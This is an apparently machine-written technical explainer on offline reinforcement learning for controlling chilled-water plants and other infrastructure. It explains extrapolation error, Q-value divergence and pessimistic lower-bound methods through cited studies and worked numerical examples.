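# Extrapolation error and pessimism in offline reinforcement learning for infrastructure control

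## Learning a controller from operating logs

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller from records of past operation, without trying actions on the live system during training. In reinforcement learning generally, a program acts, receives a reward (a score for the result), and adjusts its behavior to earn a higher total over time. In the offline version, the program has to find a better way of running the system using only a fixed set of logs from earlier operators or controllers. Some of the literature calls this "batch reinforcement learning".

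Power stations, buildings, data centers and communication networks suit learning from logs because many of them already record sensor readings and commands around the clock. But a controller that learns only from logs tends to overvalue actions the logs never contain, and in these systems a bad command can do real damage. The usual remedy is pessimism, which lowers value estimates that the data do not support. How much pessimism can help depends on what is missing from the logs, which is easiest to see by following one plant.

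### A chilled-water plant

A central plant cools many large buildings. Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, cool water to about 44°F (7°C). Pumps send the water through coils, where it takes heat out of the building's air, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors. The operator chooses a setpoint, the target temperature for the water leaving the chillers. Chillers use less energy when the setpoint is higher. PNNL's *Large Commercial Buildings* (2012), a set of training slides from a US national laboratory, gives a rule of thumb of about 2% better chiller efficiency for each degree. But the pumps may then draw more power, and on a humid day water that is too warm leaves the tenants uncomfortable. The best setpoint therefore changes with the weather and the cooling load.

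Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, put a learned controller on two real plants of this kind, and their setup illustrates most of the vocabulary. The *state* is what the sensors read at one moment. Theirs was 50 numbers, such as temperatures, flow rates and whether each machine was on, read every five minutes. The *action* is what the controller sets. Theirs had 12 parts, including a setpoint between 40 and 52°F for each chiller, but a single setpoint is enough for the example. The *reward* is the score for one step, which they defined as minus the energy the plant used in those five minutes, with separate constraints for comfort and safety. Without constraints or a penalty for warm rooms, the controller would earn the most reward by switching everything off. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action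 for every state.

A setpoint has consequences beyond the next five minutes, so the learner has to add up rewards over time. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and five-minute steps, energy used an hour from now counts at about 89% of its face value, and energy used a day from now at about 6%. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected discounted total from taking that action and following the policy afterwards:

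$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a \,\right].$$

Nobody needs to wait for the whole sum. The total from now on equals the reward of this step plus the discounted total from the next state, and the *Bellman backup* turns that identity into an update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Suppose, with invented figures, that the plant moves its setpoint from 44 to 46°F, uses 30 kWh over the next five minutes, and lands in a state whose current estimate is −2,900. The backup sets the Q-value of that move to −30 + 0.99 × (−2,900) = −2,901. Repeated over the whole log, the update carries later consequences, such as a building that slowly warms up, back to the moment of choice. The learner can then improve the policy by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

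Each row of the log contains $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$, but not $\pi(s')$, the action the new policy would take next. The operator may never have taken that action, and inflated values arise when the learner has to estimate its value. Luo and colleagues avoided this step, partly for that reason, and trained their networks to predict energy use over the next 15 minutes directly from the outcomes recorded in the data.

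The *behavior policy* is whatever chose the actions in the log. In a chilled-water plant, it is usually a set of hand-written rules called the Sequence of Operations. It can also be a mixture of policies. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) allows for such mixtures, and for data from a chemical plant's history or from simulations under various control strategies.

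### Copying the operator, learning live and learning from logs

The simplest way to learn a controller from a log is imitation learning, which trains a policy to pick the action the operator picked in each state. It needs no rewards, and a perfect copy runs the plant exactly as well as before, with the same inefficiencies. Offline reinforcement learning uses the rewards to rank actions, so it can in principle do better than the operator, but only by choosing different actions. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put "what if" questions at the core of the problem. Here, one such question is how much energy the plant would have used that afternoon at 48°F.

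An online learner can settle such a question by trying 48°F and reading the meter. Many online methods also reuse old data, and are called "off-policy" for that reason, but they keep collecting new data as the policy changes. An offline learner gets its data once, and its policy controls the plant only after training.

Some controllers used in practice fall between purely offline and online learning. Luo and colleagues began with historical logs but retrained their controller every day on fresh data, and it chose an exploratory action 5% of the time. An earlier Google controller for data-center cooling, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses as a baseline, explored by a random walk in each control variable, within a safe range and with a limit on step size.

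### Why operators train from logs

An online learner in the example plant would have to try 52°F water on a humid August afternoon to learn that it is a bad choice. Guo and Barooah (2025), in *A Central Chilled Water Plant Model for Designing Learning-Based Controllers*, warn that such exploration can push a plant outside its normal and safe operating conditions. Other systems risk more than tenants' comfort. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepThermal*, worked on coal-fired power stations, where a faulty policy could be disastrous and a learning algorithm may never be able to interact with the system during training. A large penalty in the reward does not solve this, because a learner can still select unsafe actions while it explores, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) points out.

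Live learning is also slow. One plant produces about 300 rows of data a day, and Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager expects a new controller to match the old rules within a few weeks. *Counter-Dyna* (2026), a paper on building control, states that model-free agents, which learn without a predictive model of the building, need years or decades of data.

The common way around both problems is to use a simulator, but a good one is often hard to get. Luo and colleagues had none that was accurate enough for their plants. Physics-based models of a building exist, but they take substantial effort, which the owner of an older building may not be able to justify. Existing models can also be wrong in the conditions a learner explores. Guo and Barooah took a chiller model that ships with widely used building simulators and cut the flow of condenser water, which carries heat away from the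 chiller, to a tenth of its normal value. The model predicted that the water would return at 90°C. A real plant should keep it below 48.9°C to protect the pipes and towers, and no real chiller would come near the predicted temperature. The error arose because the model had no upper limit on how much heat the condenser can transfer. This mattered little to engineers using conventional controllers, which stay in the normal range. After finding the defect, Guo and Barooah added the missing limits and published the corrected model.

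Simulators remain a viable alternative to logs. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller that trained in a physics model, starting from logged states, and then cut supply-fan energy by 20% on average in a pilot region. The simulator also let Meta's engineers train the controller on conditions absent from their operating history. Even a crude model can be enough. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) reports that Silvestri and colleagues trained a controller on a simplified thermal model backed by measured data. In a real building, it improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller without using more energy. The same review cites Wang and Hong's finding that only 11% of the building-control studies they examined had reached a real building. For power grids, *RL2Grid*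 (2025), which presents a benchmark designed with transmission operators, describes more realistic simulators as a necessary step before deployment. The case for learning from logs is strongest where no trustworthy simulator exists or is likely to be built soon.

### Why the logs are narrow

A year of five-minute rows comes to about 105,000, which sounds like plenty. Most of them are nearly the same row.

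One reason is that incumbent controllers keep a plant within a narrow operating range. According to PNNL's slides, operators generally leave the chilled-water setpoint constant. *Chilled water temperature set-point reset based on outdoor air temperature*, a study from Korea University, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Hanbat National University, treats a fixed 6°C as the conventional strategy. It found that adjusting the setpoint to the outdoor temperature would save between 3% and 8% of cooling energy, depending on the season. A log from the fixed-setpoint building contains no evidence of that saving, because every recorded setpoint is the same.

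Luo and colleagues ran into this problem. They had less than a year of data from the old rules, and many of the actions never changed in that period. Their networks learned to predict energy use from the state alone, ignoring the actions. The networks' prediction error looked fine, and the team found the fault only by changing one action at a time, for instance the setpoint by half a degree, and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected. Choosing the input variables by hand fixed much of the problem. For some relationships, such as the effect of the number of condenser pumps, they discarded the old rules' data and trained only on the new controller's exploratory data, even though they had roughly ten times as much data from the old rules. They hypothesized that the rigid rules had made the effects of different variables hard to separate, but they had no time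 for side-by-side tests on the live plants.

A setpoint that varies may still give a learner little information, because it often follows from the state by rule. One energy-code rule, which IES's *Chilled water supply temperature reset* restates for users of its building software, fixes the supply water at 44°F when it is 80°F or hotter outdoors and adjusts it with the weather when it is cooler. Over a year, such a plant logs a range of setpoints, but only one for any given weather. Warm supply water always coincides with cool weather, so a learner cannot tell from the log how much of the low energy use is due to the water. Feedback control can also mislead a learner, because a controller that cools harder when rooms are hot produces a log in which hard cooling and hot rooms occur together. *NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a set of test problems modeled on industrial practice, warns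 that a learner may infer the wrong cause and effect from such data.

Logs also tend to have little data on the conditions that operators work to prevent. Gao and colleagues observe that logs from constrained systems may contain only data that satisfy the constraints, so the learner has to respect a limit without any data from beyond it. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that data center staff tune conventional controllers conservatively to prevent overheating, and that the coverage of the resulting data is "quite narrow". *Coverage* here means how much of what a new policy would encounter, both states and actions, is represented in the logs. Emergencies do happen, as when the chillers of a data center at a Portsmouth hospital failed in record heat in June 2026 (ServerNews, *Британская больница Queen Alexandra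 объявила о критическом инциденте*, 2026), but a single plant's log may hold one such day or none.

### Untried actions and unvisited states

A log can have two kinds of gap. One is an *untried action*, where the state is familiar but the action is new. For example, the log of a plant that always runs its water at 44°F might contain hundreds of mild afternoons, with a moderate load and an outdoor temperature of 70°F, but no record of 50°F water on any of them.

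Suppose the temperature reaches 104°F while one of a plant's two chillers is out of service, and the log contains nothing similar. This is an *unvisited state*. The log has no record of any action there, including the 44°F that the plant has used for years.

In both cases the learner has to estimate a Q-value for a state-action pair it has no data on, and the error in that estimate is called *extrapolation error*. But on the mild afternoon the learner can fall back on a logged action with a known result, which it can't do on the 104°F day. The line between the two cases is less sharp than the definitions suggest. With 50 sensor readings, no state ever recurs exactly, so "absent from the logs" has to mean that no logged state is close enough, and someone has to decide how close that is.

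A new controller can also create unvisited states itself. If a new policy runs the example plant at 50°F for several hours, the coil valves open fully, the pumps speed up, and the air grows humid. By evening the plant is in a condition the old rules never led to, even though each step looked like a modest departure from them. Levine and colleagues illustrate how fast such departures can compound with a result on imitation. Suppose a copy of an ideal operator errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on the states the training data cover. Over $H$ steps, the best available guarantee on the expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the copy keeps making more. If the learner could also collect correct actions for the states it reaches itself, the guarantee would grow only as $H\epsilon$. For one day of five-minute steps and an error rate of one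 in a thousand, those terms come to about 83 and 0.3. These are worst cases, and mistakes compound less in a building that drifts back to normal overnight. Still, a policy that stays near the logged actions limits this drift into unfamiliar states.

A heat wave can push a plant outside the conditions in its log, whatever the policy does. Gao and colleagues use the term "external factors" for influences that affect a system but that the system cannot affect in return. In the server rooms that Zhan, Zhu and colleagues studied, these were the servers' power draw and the temperature of the water arriving at the cooling units. For the chilled-water plant, they include the weather and the number of people in the building. The equipment also changes. Luo and colleagues describe chillers that lose capacity over months as scale and dirt build up, then recover at once when someone cleans them, and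 temperature sensors that drift until a recalibration makes the readings jump. A fault or a newly installed chiller can also put the plant in a state that is missing from the log.

The same state, a tripped chiller on a hot afternoon, can result from a mechanical fault or from a controller that raised the setpoint too quickly. PNNL's slides tell operators to raise the setpoint half a degree at a time because a faster change can trip the chiller.

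## How values of untried actions become inflated

The Bellman backup needs a value for the new policy's next action, $\pi(s')$, even if the operator never took that action. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) introduced the term "extrapolation error" for the resulting error, which enters value learning when the state-action pairs in the log differ from those the current policy visits.

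### Where the error comes from

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trace the error to three causes. The simplest is *absent data*. If the log has no rows near $(s', \pi(s'))$, the estimate there can be arbitrarily bad. The size of the error depends on how much similar data exists and how the network generalizes from it.

*Model bias* affects even state-action pairs that are in the log. The backup averages over the next states recorded there, and their frequencies in a finite log differ from their true probabilities. Suppose a chiller trips once in every thousand starts at a certain load, and the log holds 200 such starts. Most likely none of them ended in a trip, so the backup gives a trip zero probability.

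The third cause is *training mismatch*. Training minimizes the network's average error over the rows of the log, so the fit is best where the operator spent the most time. A policy that operates elsewhere relies on the network where its fit is worst. Giving more weight to rows that resemble the new policy's choices helps only if the log contains such rows. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) also notes that reweighting cannot reconstruct a state-action pair that is absent from the data.

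For a system with a finite number of states and actions, the error has an exact formula. Let $p_M(s'|s,a)$ be the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, and let $p_{\mathcal B}(s'|s,a)$ be the frequency with which it does so in the log $\mathcal B$. Call the gap between the two $\Delta(s') = p_M - p_{\mathcal B}$. A pair that never occurs in the log keeps whatever Q-value it had before training. Write $Q^\pi$ for the true value of the policy and $Q^\pi_{\mathcal B}$ for the value computed from the log. The error $\epsilon(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi_{\mathcal B}(s,a)$ then satisfies

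$$\begin{aligned}\epsilon(s,a) ={} &\sum_{s'} \Delta(s')\,\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, Q^\pi_{\mathcal B}(s', \pi(s')) \,\big] \\ &+ \gamma \sum_{s'} p_M(s'|s,a)\,\epsilon(s', \pi(s')).\end{aligned}$$

With this sign convention, a negative $\epsilon$ means the learner overvalues the pair. The first line measures how far the log's frequencies are from the true ones, weighted by the corresponding values. The second line adds the error of the next action, discounted by $\gamma$.

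If an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome, one row is enough to make the first line zero for that state-action pair. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in such a system, the policy's error is zero for all rewards if and only if the policy takes only actions that the log contains for the states it visits. If outcomes are random, it may take infinitely many rows to make the first line zero, even for a pair in the log.

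The second line shows why even an action with plenty of data can be overvalued. Suppose an untried action has a true value of 0 but starts training with an estimated value of 50, and the policy picks it in some state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, any action that always leads to that state is overvalued by 45, even if it appears in the log ten thousand times.

### How the error spreads

Overvaluation comes from choosing the action with the highest estimated value. The formula allows errors in either direction, so a learner that averaged them would be too optimistic about some actions and too pessimistic about others. Suppose a plant's logged setpoint is worth −2,900, ten untried setpoints are each worth −2,950, and each untried estimate is independently off by 100, up or down with equal odds. The estimates are right on average, but there is a 1,023 in 1,024 chance that at least one of the ten appears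 to be worth −2,850 and so looks better than the logged setpoint.

Many algorithms for continuous actions replace the explicit search for the best action with a second network, the *actor*, trained to output actions with high Q-values. The Q-network is then called the *critic*. The problem remains because, as Levine and colleagues point out, the actor will learn to produce actions with wrongly inflated values if it can. Process engineers often write $Q$ as a cost to minimize, and the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* describes the same error in that case as a cost estimate that is too low.

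The backup then copies the inflated value into the training target of the preceding logged action, and from there into the targets of the actions before that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, notes that online Q-learning has this problem too, and that the offline version adds a second one, since the selected action may lie outside the data altogether. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put a bound on the accumulation. Let $\zeta_k$ be the total error after round $k$ of training, and $\delta_k$ the new error made in fitting that round's targets. Then

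$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

If the new error never exceeded some $\delta$ anywhere, the total would level off at or below $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 times $\delta$ for a discount factor of 0.99. But training directly reduces $\delta_k$ only on logged pairs, so it can be large on untried actions.

An online learner makes the same mistakes, but it then tries the overvalued action and the estimate falls. Fujimoto and colleagues note that optimism can even be useful online, because it leads the learner to try the actions it has the least data on. An offline learner can't try the overvalued action, so the estimate stays high and is still used to compute the targets.

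During training, this inflation concerns untried actions rather than unvisited states. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observes that the backup never evaluates the Q-network in an unvisited state, because each next state $s'$ comes from the log. Strictly, this holds only for an unbroken log. If rows are missing, $s'$ may have no row of its own, which leaves the learner without a recorded action for that state. The policy may also meet unvisited states once it runs the plant.

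More data of the same kind does not fix the problem. Kumar and colleagues trained a standard actor-critic algorithm on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. The policy's actual returns were negative while its Q-values were large and positive, and enlarging the dataset did not close the gap. Levine and colleagues describe the typical learning curve as "unlearning": the policy improves at first, then gets sharply worse as training continues. This differs from overfitting, which looks similar but should fade as the dataset grows. A plant operator who has only logged data cannot see when the policy's performance peaks, and so cannot stop training there as they could with a simulator.

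The usual stabilizers from online learning do not fix the overvaluation either. Double Q-learning uses a second value estimate to curb the bias from maximization, and a target network, a delayed copy of the Q-network, keeps the targets from moving too fast. According to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), a process-control paper, these measures and very large datasets reduce the overvaluation only slightly.

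### A worked example

In a simple example, a plant has one state and two actions. The logged action earns a reward of 1 and leaves the plant in the same state, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its true value is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. The untried action trips the plant, which then earns nothing. The log has no record of the trip, and the network, generalizing from the logged action, estimates the untried action's value at $k$ times the logged action's.

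If $k$ is greater than 1, the untried action looks better, so the backup for the logged action uses the untried action's value:

$$Q \leftarrow 1 + 0.9\,k\,Q.$$

As long as $0.9k$ is below 1, repeated backups settle at $Q = 1/(1 - 0.9k)$.

| $k$ | Value at which the logged action settles |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | 10 (correct) |
| 1.05 | 18 |
| 1.10 | 100 |
| 1.11 | 1,000 |
| 1.12 | none: it grows without limit |

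The threshold is $k = 1/0.9$, or about 1.11. Below it, modestly misjudging one action can still multiply the estimated value of another action that the log describes perfectly. At $k = 1.10$, starting from zero, the estimate reaches the correct value of 10 after about eleven backups and then keeps climbing toward 100, with nothing in the log to show when it was correct.

A longer horizon lowers the threshold at which the values diverge. With the discount factor of 0.99 used for the chilled-water plant, they diverge when $k$ is above about 1.01. But any $k$ above 1, even one too small to cause divergence, makes the policy prefer the untried action and trip the plant on its first step.

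A fixed $k$ is a simplification, but real networks behave in a similar way. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, studied what happens when a training step raises the value of a logged pair $x$. Because both values depend on the same weights, the step also moves the value of $x^*$, the next state paired with the policy's preferred action. Let $G(x^*, x)$ measure how strongly a training step on $x$ moves the value of $x^*$. With a single logged pair, training diverges if

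$$\gamma\, G(x^*, x) > G(x, x).$$

The target then rises faster than the prediction being trained to match it. The ratio $G(x^*,x)/G(x,x)$ corresponds to $k$, and the threshold is again $1/\gamma$. Yue and colleagues call this loop "self-excitation". For a whole dataset, they replace the ratio with the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the same quantities, and training diverges when that eigenvalue is positive.

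They tested their theory in one run by fitting a line to training steps 450 to 500 and predicting that the network would break down at step 605, which it did. Their analysis leaves out target networks, which most practical algorithms use, so such exact forecasts may not carry over to those algorithms. It does show that a $k$ above 1.11 is not unusual. In a small network with two inputs, changing the output at one point near the origin changed the output at a distant point by about 4.5 times as much.

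### Three experiments with a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. In each experiment, one agent generated data by acting in the simulator, and a second agent, with its own random starting weights, learned from that data alone. Both agents used DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.99 and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

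The experiments differed in the data the second agent learned from. In the *final buffer* experiment, the first agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise added to its actions, which was meant to give broad coverage, and the second agent then learned from the full record. In the *concurrent* experiment, the two agents trained side by side for a million steps on the same growing record, with less noise. In the *imitation* experiment, the second agent learned from a million steps recorded from a fully trained expert. The team trained 15 agents and kept the best five as experts.

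The second agent did much worse than the first in all three experiments. To check its Q-values, the team ran its policy in the simulator from 100 recorded state-action pairs and added up the actual rewards. The Q-values were unstable with the broad data and diverged with the expert data.

The concurrent result is the most informative because it rules out many other explanations. Both agents used the same algorithm on the same data, yet the second performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's remained stable. Only the first agent's choices were recorded in the data. When it overvalued an action, it tried the action, and the disappointing result was added to the data. The second agent's errors were not corrected this way because its choices were never added.

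In the same paper, plain imitation of the expert did better on this dataset than any other method, so the data held what an agent needed to hop. But an expert takes almost no bad actions, so a value learner trained on its record sees almost no examples of how badly they turn out. The second agent assigned high values to non-expert actions and soon began to take them.

An example from the paper's supplement shows that this failure can occur without neural networks. It has two states and two actions, and the only reward is 1 for taking action A in the first state. The best policy alternates between A in the first state and B in the second, and the data contain only those two steps. A kernel method, which estimates an action's value from the nearest recorded uses of that action, therefore has one example of each. With a discount factor of 0.9, it assigns A a value of 5.26 and B a value of 4.74.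 These values are correct for the recorded steps, but the method applies them in both states, so it always chooses A, which is the wrong action in the second state. A building log in which the setpoint follows the weather by rule has the same defect because each setpoint occurs in only one kind of weather.

### When ordinary methods do work

Standard algorithms sometimes learn well from fixed data. Fujimoto and colleagues found that DDPG did so on two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from just 5,000 steps of random actions. The problems were small enough for random actions to cover them, which left few untried actions to overvalue.

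Agarwal and colleagues trained standard algorithms on the entire training history of an Atari-playing agent, 50 million steps, and matched an online learner. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) reported a conflicting result using 10 million steps from one partially trained agent. The standard algorithms performed worse than the agent that had produced the data, even though Atari games have few possible actions. The two results are compatible if the variety of the data matters more than its volume, since a full training history contains the choices of many successive policies, including their mistakes. The variety needed depends on the task, however. Hopper's final buffer was also a training history, and a million noisy steps of it were not enough.

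Most infrastructure logs resemble the less favorable case in this comparison. The single Atari agent still took a random action 20% of the time in four out of five games, while a chilled-water plant run by fixed rules may go a year without a random action.

### Why the estimates so often slope upward

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value favors actions whose values are overestimated. The networks' shape can also inflate values. Most Q-networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Far from its training data, such a network becomes linear. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) identifies this as a key factor in extrapolation error. If the estimated value rises toward the edge of the logged actions, it keeps rising beyond it. Suppose a log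 contains setpoints between 43 and 46°F, and 46°F did best. The network may extend that trend to the 52°F limit, although somewhere in between the air becomes too humid and the pumps' extra energy use cancels the savings.

The paper therefore separates untried actions that lie between logged ones from those that lie beyond them. Data on both sides constrain the estimate between 43 and 46°F, while above 46°F the data lie on only one side.

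The researchers trained Q-networks using only the next actions recorded in the data, which excluded the feedback loop in the worked example. They then found the action with the highest Q-value in each state and measured its size as a fraction of the largest possible action. In four datasets from simulated robot tasks, the logged actions averaged between 0.62 and 0.84, while the highest-valued actions averaged between 0.95 and 0.99. Yue and colleagues had seen policies drift to the edge of the action range in the same way. The best action in some tasks is extreme, so these figures do not prove that every such value was wrong. But the best action is unlikely to be at the limit in nearly every state of all four tasks.

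One countermeasure is *layer normalization*, which rescales the signals inside each layer of the network to a standard mean and spread, so the output cannot grow without limit as the input moves away from the data. Yue and colleagues found that this stabilized Q-values without forcing the policy to stay near the logged actions. They also cut the datasets to a random 1% of their rows, which left many next states without a row of their own. Every method they tried then diverged, including ones designed to be pessimistic. Adding layer normalization raised the total score of conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method, from about 50 to 300 over nine tasks. It made little difference on the full datasets.

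However, a ceiling on the values does not make them fall. In the 2025 measurements, the highest-valued actions stayed at the limit with layer normalization, at 0.94 to 0.99. The remedy proposed there is to combine layer normalization with *reward scaling*, which multiplies every reward by a large constant. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but the larger targets force the network to draw finer distinctions between inputs. Similarly, a staircase with five steps can follow the line $y = x$ from 0 to 1 with an error of at most 0.2, but for $y = 5x$ the same five steps give an error of up to 1, and only more steps can reduce it. Layer normalization is necessary because it fixes the size of the internal signals, so the network cannot simply stretch them to match the larger targets.

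When the network distinguishes actions more finely, training on a logged action has less effect on its estimates for distant ones. The network's outputs start near zero, and training raises them toward positive targets where there are data. Far from the data, they stay low. The researchers demonstrated this on a cone-shaped function that rises in every direction from the center, with training data only from a disc in the middle. The estimates outside the disc rose sharply without layer normalization, but fell below the values inside when the researchers used it and scaled the targets up 100 times.

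Those low estimates are inaccurate, because the true cone keeps rising outside the disc. The researchers wanted them low anyway. They reasoned that a network cannot learn from its data how the trend continues beyond it, so its values outside the data should stay below the best value within it. This sacrifices accuracy to keep the policy to actions the data covers.

The full algorithm, PARS, adds a penalty that trains the network to give the lowest possible value to impossible actions, which lie 100 to 1,000 times beyond the real limits. This makes the value estimates slope downward outside the data. Placing the penalty closer to the real limits hurt performance, apparently because it distorted the values of feasible actions. On AntMaze, a set of tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot navigates mazes, PARS averaged 81.6 points, against 60.6 for the best earlier methods in the comparison.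 In separate tests, performance with layer normalization improved steadily as the reward scale grew, and the penalty improved it further.

These were all simulated robots, and the method works best when Q-values are positive. If a plant's reward is minus the energy used, every realistic value is far below zero, so an untried action whose estimate has stayed near zero looks like the best one. The paper suggests shifting the rewards until they are positive overall. In a plant that uses about 30 kWh per step, adding 40 to every reward would turn a value of −3,000 into one of +1,000 at a discount factor of 0.99. The ranking of policies would stay the same as long as the plant never shuts down. If a trip ends the run, the added constant also rewards the controller for every step it keeps the plant running.

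## Pessimism as a lower bound on value

PARS lowers its estimates outside the data by shaping how a network fits them, but pessimism in its exact form needs no network. The learner estimates the value of each action, subtracts a penalty that is larger where there is less data, and picks the action with the highest penalized estimate. If the penalty is large enough, this estimate is a *lower confidence bound*, which the true value is very unlikely to fall below.

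### Two setpoints

Suppose a log contains two setpoints for the same operating state, and each record has a score, where higher is better. Setpoint A averages 10 over 400 records, and setpoint B averages 12 over 4. The penalty is 10 divided by the square root of the number of records.

| Setpoint | Average | Records | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 400 | 10/20 = 0.5 | 9.5 |
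| B | 12 | 4 | 10/2 = 5 | 7 |

A learner that compares averages picks B, but a pessimistic learner picks A. If B's average stayed at 12, the pessimistic learner would switch to B at the 17th record.

The square root appears because the random error in an average of $n$ independent measurements shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) analyzes rules of this form and gives a constant that makes the penalty large enough. With $k$ actions and noise of about 1 in each record, a penalty of $\sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)}/\sqrt{n}$ puts all the scores below their true means at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For two setpoints and 95% confidence, the constant is about 2.7. A constant of 10 therefore suits records with noise of about 3.7.

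Choosing the action with the highest average recorded reward favors actions whose averages are too high by chance. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) point out in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* that actions with few records benefit most, because their averages vary the most.

An estimate that is too high also does more harm than one that is too low. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove this for any choice based on estimates. Let $f(x)$ be the true value of option $x$ and $\hat f(x)$ its estimate. Let $x^*$ be the best option and $\hat x$ the one with the highest estimate. Then

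$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \le \min_x \big\{ [f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat f(x)] \big\} + \max_x \big\{ \hat f(x) - f(x) \big\}.$$

The first term is small if at least one good option has an estimate that is not much too low, while the second is small only if no option has an estimate that is much too high. Subtracting a penalty from each estimate increases underestimation and reduces overestimation. This usually helps, because a learner needs only one good option with a decent estimate, but a single inflated estimate among thousands can make it choose badly.

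### Pessimistic value iteration

A setpoint also affects the states that follow, so the learner has to apply the penalty at every step. Jin and colleagues do this with *pessimistic value iteration*. It treats a run of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. An energy-saving plant could score each step as one minus the fraction of its maximum power that it used. The method starts with $\hat V_{H+1} = 0$, since nothing remains to earn after the last step, and works backward through $h = H, H-1, \dots, 1$:

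$$\begin{aligned}
\bar Q_h(s,a) &= \hat r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat p_h(s'|s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s') - \Gamma_h(s,a),\\
\hat Q_h(s,a) &= \min\{\max\{\bar Q_h(s,a),\, 0\},\ H-h+1\},\\
\hat\pi_h(s) &= \arg\max_a \hat Q_h(s,a), \qquad \hat V_h(s) = \max_a \hat Q_h(s,a).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\hat r_h(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $\hat p_h(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that $s'$ comes next, both estimated from the log. $\hat V_{h+1}(s')$ is the pessimistic value of that next state, computed in the previous round. Without the penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, the first line would be an ordinary undiscounted Bellman backup. The second line keeps the estimate $\hat Q_h$ within the possible range, because each of the $H-h+1$ remaining steps earns a reward between 0 and 1. The policy $\hat\pi_h$ picks the action with the highest pessimistic value, and that value becomes $\hat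 V_h(s)$.

Penalties accumulate as values are passed back from later steps to earlier ones. Suppose a plant has two steps left, morning and afternoon, and the penalty for an action with $n$ records is $1/\sqrt{n}$. The plant will be in one of two states in the afternoon. In the first, the best action averages 0.9 over 4 records, which gives a pessimistic value of 0.4. In the second, the best action averages 0.7 over 400 records, which gives 0.65. One morning action leads to each state, and both have 400 records and an average reward of 0.5. Their pessimistic values are 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.85 and 0.5 + 0.65 − 0.05 = 1.10, so the learner takes the second. Without penalties it would have preferred the first, by 1.4 to 1.2. The preference reverses because the first morning action, though well covered itself, leads to a state where the best action has little data.

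The only condition on the penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ is that, with probability at least $1-\xi$, it is at least as large as the error in the estimated backup for every state, action and step at once. The designer chooses a small value for $\xi$. The penalty needs to cover only the error of a single backup, because the recursion adds up the errors across steps.

For a system with a finite number of states and actions, Jin and colleagues use $\beta/\sqrt{N_h(s,a)+1}$, where $N_h(s,a)$ is the number of records of that pair at that step and $\beta$ grows with the length of the run. Counting exact matches would be useless in a real plant, where states never recur exactly. Their more general version describes each pair by a list of features $\phi(s,a)$ and assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. The penalty becomes

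$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

where $\Lambda_h$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the logged pairs at step $h$. It is small for pairs whose features resemble combinations that are common in the log, and large in directions where the log barely varies. This lets a learner draw on similar records, but the condition above then depends on the linear assumption being true.

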